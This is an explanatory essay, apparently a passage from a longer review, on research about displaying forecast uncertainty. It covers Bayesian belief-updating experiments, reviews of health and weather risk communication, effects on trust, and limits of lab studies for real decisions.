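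Two displays can differ in performance even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose the council's staff averaged 60 points with the interval display and 63 with the dot display, each with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% intervals, 57.1 to 62.9 and 60.1 to 65.9, overlap. But the same people produced both averages, and the standard error of the difference is also 1.5. Before the prior is applied, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 5.9, which excludes zero. The analyst should calculate the difference within each posterior draw and plot those differences.

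### Comparing a reader's beliefs with Bayes' rule

Researchers also use "posterior" for what a reader believes after seeing a chart. They ask people what they believe, show them data and ask again, then compare the second answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. This method starts from each person's own prior, unlike the rational benchmark, which starts from how the experimenter generated the trials.

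Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, give an example about dementia in care homes. A Beta(2, 10) distribution can represent the prior of someone who thinks about 10% of residents have dementia and is as sure as if they had seen one case among ten residents. This person then sees a survey in which 420 of 1,000 residents have dementia. To apply Bayes' rule, the researcher adds the 420 cases to the first parameter and the 580 other residents to the second. The result, Beta(422, 590), has a mean of 41.7%, so the survey should almost entirely replace the earlier guess.

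Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, tested how closely people follow this rule. In their first study, 50 people saw survey results about mental health among women in the technology industry. Only two came within one percentage point of the most likely value under Bayes' rule, while 22 gave the data too much weight and 17 gave their prior too much. The group's combined belief was close to the Bayesian answer, but this doesn't mean that a typical person was nearly right, because the researchers averaged the two Beta numbers, which gives confident people more influence.

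The second study, with 800 participants, compared a survey of 158 people with one of 750,000. From each participant's two answers, the researchers calculated how many observations would have justified the change between them under Bayes' rule. The median was 41 for the small survey and 52 for the large one. When they swapped the sample sizes between the two topics, the pattern followed the sample size.

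Part of this apparent failure to understand sample size could be reasonable. Suppose a reader suspects that a survey's method could put it off by about 5 percentage points, an error that a bigger sample wouldn't reduce. For a proportion of 42%, the small survey then gives the reader about as much information as 60 answers from a perfectly random sample, and the large one only about as much as 100.

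In the third study, animated draws brought people's answers slightly closer to those given by Bayes' rule. For the large survey, the median sample size implied by their answers rose from 216 to 734, still about a thousandth of the actual size.

The 2020 experiment, with 4,800 people, looked separately at the centre and spread of people's beliefs. People usually got the centre about right but remained too uncertain, especially after seeing a sample of 5,208. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) reports a related problem from a paid experiment, in which people updated their beliefs without responding to how spread out a prior distribution was.

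Kim and colleagues tried two ways to help people follow Bayes' rule. They either told people how many times more information the data contained than their prior, or showed them a drawing of the belief that the rule prescribed. In a sample of 158, both methods brought people closer to the rule than a shaded interval did. In a larger sample of 5,208, only the drawing helped, and only when the topic was dementia. It didn't help when the topic was opinions on abortion, where people were more likely to suspect that the data had been manipulated. People can also copy the drawing, so a closer match may not mean that they understood the data better.

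None of these studies asked people to act on their beliefs, and an error in spread doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If a payoff rises steadily with the true proportion, the best action depends only on the centre of the belief, so overestimating the uncertainty does no harm. The spread matters when the payoff depends on whether the proportion passes a threshold. Someone who expects a candidate to get 57% of a two-way vote, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, should be almost certain of a win. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of a win falls to 92%, which could change how much the person is willing to bet.

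## How far the experiments reach

A posterior distribution from one experiment describes a display's effect for the people, forecasts and payoffs in that experiment. The effect elsewhere is less certain. The council's 3-point gain from the dotplot had a standard error of 1.5, which under a flat prior gives a 98% chance that the true gain was above zero. If the true gain also varies between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the prediction for a new setting has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 3²), or 3.4, and the chance of a gain there is only 81%.

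To estimate how much an effect varies, researchers need to make the same comparison in several settings. Adding a percentage to a temperature forecast saved $49, $49 and $32 a night in three of the road-salting experiments, so that effect seems fairly stable, at least within the game. Interval plots performed badly in the bus experiment but well in the investment experiment. Literature reviews help show which findings have been tested widely enough to rely on.

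### What researchers measured

Hullman and colleagues divided the 86 studies in their survey into 372 analyses, each following one measure from research question to result. The aim was to improve accuracy in 134 analyses (36%) and decision quality in 14 (4%). Participants chose a hypothetical action in 31 analyses and wagered money on a choice in none, although some studies, including the bus experiment, paid bonuses. Only 98 analyses (26%) included a display without uncertainty. The others may show which of several displays worked best, but not whether any of them worked better than a single number. The survey ends in 2018, so it excludes the fantasy-sports experiment and other later paid decision studies.

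Research on maps has similar problems. *Evaluating the effect of visually represented geodata uncertainty on decision-making* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies of how showing uncertainty on maps affects reasoning and decisions. Hullman and colleagues summarise this review of 43 studies, along with an earlier one by the same team, and report that many evaluations used simplified visual tasks and improvised designs. Someone choosing a flood map should check whether a study's participants had to do anything like plan a route or decide whether to evacuate.

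In the largest count, *Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (2024), Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues coded 413 experiments published up to 2020. Of these, 330 measured what people perceived or understood, 204 measured behaviour or decisions, and 37 measured trust. Experiments measuring decisions look much more common than in the 2019 survey, partly because Lammers and colleagues counted whole publications and included experiments on words and numbers.

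Researchers named no theory for nearly half of the experiments (190). Their results are harder to apply elsewhere because a theory can help readers judge which differences between settings matter. For example, if dotplots help because people count dots, they should fail when two forecasts have the same count, as they did in the croissant-chart experiment.

The percentages are approximate. Lammers and colleagues trained software on 35 studies they considered highly relevant, used it to rank 100,000 search results, and stopped after screening 1,200. Their sample therefore probably favours research that resembles those 35 studies.

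### What the health and weather reviews found

The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviews experiments on presenting health statistics to the public and grades the evidence. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers 161 articles about reading a single probability, such as the chance of a side effect. It groups the results into 466 findings, only 67 of which concern what people did or intended to do. The table shows some of the comparisons for those outcomes.

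| Comparison | Findings | Effect on intentions or behaviour | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "rare" instead of numbers | 10 | Words had more influence | Strong |
| Chance of success instead of chance of failure | 3 | People were more willing to choose the treatment | Strong |
| "1 in 20" instead of "5%" | 3 | "1 in 20" had more influence | Moderate |
| Adding an anecdote | 4 | Intentions moved in the direction of the anecdote | Moderate |
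| One type of graphic instead of another | 3 | No difference | Moderate |
| Graphics instead of numbers | 6 | Results conflicted | Insufficient |
| Showing uncertainty about the probability | 1 | No difference | Insufficient |

The top two grades look generous. Under the team's own rules, mixed positive and null results can earn at most a "moderate" grade. But two of the ten findings on words and one of the three on describing success showed no effect.

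All the effects with moderate or strong support come from changes to words and numbers. For a designer presenting a single yes-or-no risk, the wording beside the chart may therefore matter more than the choice between a bar and an icon array. The same probably holds when people compare two risks. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found that relative differences influenced people more than absolute ones. If a drug lowers a risk from 4% to 2%, "cuts the risk in half" sounds more impressive than "reduces the risk by 2 percentage points". These reviews contain much less about how to draw a whole distribution of temperatures or arrival times.

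For weather, the broadest review is *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, by Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020). They began with 327 studies and planned to add new ones as they appeared. They found that simple probabilistic forecasts led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding than single-value forecasts in nearly all the studies that compared them. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, also emphasises these benefits, provided that forecasters present the probabilities well. But the team found no single best way to draw them.

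Most of these studies came from earlier reviews and chains of citations, which brought in fields such as health. The team's search of the weather and climate literature produced only 29. A recommendation in a weather review may therefore rest on evidence about something else. For example, Ripberger and colleagues advise against bar charts for probabilities partly because of experiments on within-the-bar bias, but the bars in those experiments showed averages rather than probabilities.

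### Small effects on credibility

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles. Telling people about epistemic uncertainty, meaning gaps in knowledge, raised perceived credibility by 0.09 standard deviations and had no significant effect on attitudes. Telling them about disagreement between experts made attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, and telling them about technical uncertainty, such as margins of error, did so by 0.15. Neither affected credibility.

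These are very small differences. If two groups' ratings differ by 0.1 standard deviations, a random person from the higher group will give a higher rating than a random person from the lower group about 53% of the time. An experiment needs around 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. With 40 per group, as in the bus experiment, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or more, so a small study that finds no harm to trust has ruled out only a large loss.

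The result for technical uncertainty matters most here because that kind of uncertainty is the closest to a probabilistic forecast. The result also complicates the earlier conclusion, from the 48 experiments covered in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, that most of the harmful effects came from showing disagreement or conflict between scientists.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in whoever provided the information. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a survey experiment with 10,519 people, which found that giving a range for a COVID-19 statistic may slightly reduce trust in the number, but not in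 its source.

Most of the studies that Dries and colleagues reviewed used invented communicators, who have no reputation to lose. People could respond differently to a weather service or central bank with a long record. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports one of the few tests in a real setting, which ran on the BBC News website. Across four of its experiments, numerical ranges lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations.

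### Who took part and what they stood to lose

Many of the experiments on forecast displays recruited students or people who do online tasks for pay. Ripberger and colleagues note that participants in experiments on numerical formats are rarely representative of the US population. Reviews of risk communication draw mostly on health research and lean towards North America and Europe, according to *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025).

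An unrepresentative sample distorts the average effect only if the display works differently for different people. Suppose a dotplot adds 6 points for people who are comfortable with numbers and 1 point for everyone else. If 80% of an online sample is comfortable with numbers, the average gain is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1, or 5 points. In a town where the share is 40%, the average gain is 3 points. Readers can do this calculation for their own audience if a study reports results by group, but only 14% of the analyses in the 2019 survey examined how results varied with user characteristics.

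Such differences occur with real forecast maps. *Communicating geospatially varying risk of storm surge to diverse audiences* reports a large survey by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research about maps of storm surge (seawater that a storm pushes onto land). The maps generally worked, but less well for several vulnerable groups. Race, income and map-reading ability affected how well people connected the risk on the map to a place.

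The stakes are usually small too. In LeClerc's road-salting game, saving $49 a night was worth at most 5 cents in real money. Larger payments might make people study the display more carefully, which could widen the gap between formats or help people decide well despite a poor format. Lammers and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical choices departed further from expected-utility theory than choices about money did, so a patient deciding about surgery may behave differently from someone playing for a bonus, even a large one.

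Few experiments on forecast displays have tested professional users, and there is little reason to assume that format doesn't affect them. In one study that Ripberger and colleagues describe, emergency managers avoided risks more often when researchers described the options in terms of gains instead of losses. In two others, both experts and laypeople thought an event was more likely towards the end of a forecast period. But professionals have practice, colleagues and standard procedures, which could reduce the effect of a display on the final decision. Someone buying a system for a control room should test it on operators following their normal procedures.

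### Intentions instead of acts

Researchers can't randomly assign people to face a real hurricane, so they ask people what they would do. Demuth, Wilhelmi and colleagues (2026), in *The Roles of Place Attachment and Geovisualizations on Hurricane Storm Surge Risk*, surveyed 1,442 people living in areas of Georgia and South Carolina at risk of storm surge, a much more relevant sample than the usual online one. Participants saw different maps and 3D images of a forecast flood, with a hypothetical home marked on them. They then rated their risk and their intentions to evacuate, take other precautions, follow the forecasts and obey local officials.

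A realistic three-dimensional image made people think flooding was more likely, but the effects on intentions were harder to explain. With several of the displays, people whose home was just outside the forecast flood area intended more strongly to act than people whose home was inside it, even though they thought their risk was lower (Society for Risk Analysis, *New Research Finds Connection to Place Predicts Hurricane*, 2026). The home was only 0.23 miles from the forecast flood, so the researchers suspect that people treated the flood's edge as more precise than it was.

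A study that measured only perceived risk would have missed the reversal and might have suggested that people outside the line were less likely to act. Measuring intentions is better, but people can say they intend to evacuate without having the car, hotel money or time off work that leaving may require. If people inside the line were more aware of those obstacles, they might have given more realistic answers, and the reversal would then be weak evidence about who would actually leave. This is only one possible explanation, and testing it would require records of what people did in a storm.

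Health research has the same gap. Most of the behaviour that Ancker and colleagues reviewed was self-reported, and they say that many communication studies measure immediate responses instead of later behaviour. A weather app could provide better evidence by randomly assigning displays to consenting users and recording what they do, such as when they leave for the bus. For evacuations, researchers could combine surveys with anonymous movement data, although they would have to avoid giving anyone a warning already known to be worse.

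### Short exposure and rare events

A commuter may use the same display every day for years, but even results from late trials may reflect only an hour's experience. None of the 372 analyses in the 2019 survey was designed to measure whether people got better with a display over time, although the bus experiment, which the survey includes, did track learning over 40 trials. Lammers and colleagues limited their review to immediate effects.

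Forty trials also aren't enough to learn about rare events from experience. Suppose sandbags cost £100 and prevent £20,000 of flood damage. They are worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 0.5%. If the chance is exactly 0.5% on every trial, 82% of participants will see no flood in 40 trials, and may conclude that it is safe to ignore the forecast. A 20-dot plot can't show a risk that small, because each dot represents 5%. The main decision experiments had much higher thresholds for acting: about 5% for the bus, 17% for the roads, 20% for the alpacas and 35% for the power grid.

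Limited evidence suggests that format matters differently for rare events. Ripberger and colleagues report that people are particularly likely to misinterpret percentages for rare events. Ancker and colleagues describe an experiment in which icon arrays with more icons made people more worried about two rare side effects but not about two common ones.

Extreme events also tend to have skewed distributions, while the fantasy-sports and croissant-chart experiments used symmetrical normal ones. For example, a storm-surge forecast might have a median of 0.5 metres and a long upper tail, with a 1.3% chance of exceeding 3 metres (a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8). A reader who imagines a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation will put that chance at about 0.02%, around 60 times too low. People often imagine a bell shape when they see an interval,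 so an interval plot that works for temperatures could be dangerous for floods. A designer can avoid the problem by stating the chance of exceeding the critical level.

### Repeated results and unstable rankings

Ripberger and colleagues cite 15 papers for their finding that probabilistic forecasts beat single-value ones, and Susan Joslyn is an author of at least eight. Other teams reached the same finding, but the evidence would be stronger if the 15 papers came from 15 different groups.

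Reviews can also hide how rarely researchers repeat each other's work. Lammers and colleagues excluded pure replications, and Ripberger and colleagues included only studies with new findings. The problem is easier to see in the health review, where eight of the 19 comparisons graded for effects on behaviour or intentions have insufficient evidence, mostly because they have only one or two usable findings each.

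When one experiment compares many displays, the winner is especially uncertain. If ten equally good displays are each used by 40 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, each display's mean score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The highest and lowest means will then differ by about 5 points on average by chance alone. The choice of analysis can matter as much as chance. For example, the 50-dot plot lost its lead in the second analysis of the bus data. A broad difference that survives several reasonable analyses is more trustworthy than the exact order of the displays.

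### Whether format is the real obstacle

In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury argues that forecasters are working on the wrong problem. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so forecasters give precise answers to questions the officials haven't asked. If a minister's briefing includes a percentage, officials may send it back as too technical before the minister sees it. The adviser doubts that small gains in accuracy matter to decision-makers, and thinks numbers are most useful when they show that two people in the same meeting have forecasts 40 percentage points apart.

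If a minister would choose the same policy whatever a forecast showed, the forecast addresses the wrong question. Under the rational benchmark it has no value of information, and even a perfect chart can't improve the decision. The experiments avoid this problem by giving participants a forecast that is relevant to their decision and making sure they see it.

Suppose 20% of useful forecasts reach the decision-maker, who gains 60% of their value. The organisation then gets 12% of the value the forecasts could provide. A better display that raises the 60% to 75% would increase this to 15%. Getting twice as many forecasts to the decision-maker would instead increase it to 24%. Because the two percentages are multiplied, a better display adds more value when more forecasts get through.

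The essay is based on one person's experience and doesn't count how many forecasts officials ignored or removed. Its author now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which offers workshops to governments, and complains that funders prefer research and forecasting platforms to this kind of work. Some of the examples also suggest that format mattered. The author worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and officials who rejected a percentage as too technical might have kept the forecast if it had been written as a plain sentence.

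Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, some of them at the German weather service, write that weather forecasters still rarely pass on probabilities to outside users, partly because they worry about explaining them to laypeople. *People don't understand probabilities*, a conference review, calls the belief that people can't understand probabilities a significant obstacle in itself. Experiments on format can help by showing forecasters that the public can use a probabilistic display.

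A government department could test the adviser's view by randomly assigning briefings to present a forecast in words, as a percentage or as a chart. Separately, it could randomly choose half of the teams to work out with the decision-maker which question to forecast. Researchers would record whether the forecast stayed in the briefing and whether it changed the recommendation or the decision. If choosing a better question changed decisions in every format, and the format made little difference, the adviser would be largely right.

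Before anyone makes a chart, the forecaster can do a simpler check by asking the decision-maker what they would do if the probability were 20% and what they would do if it were 80%. If the answers are the same, and no probability outside that range would change them, the forecaster needs to forecast something else.
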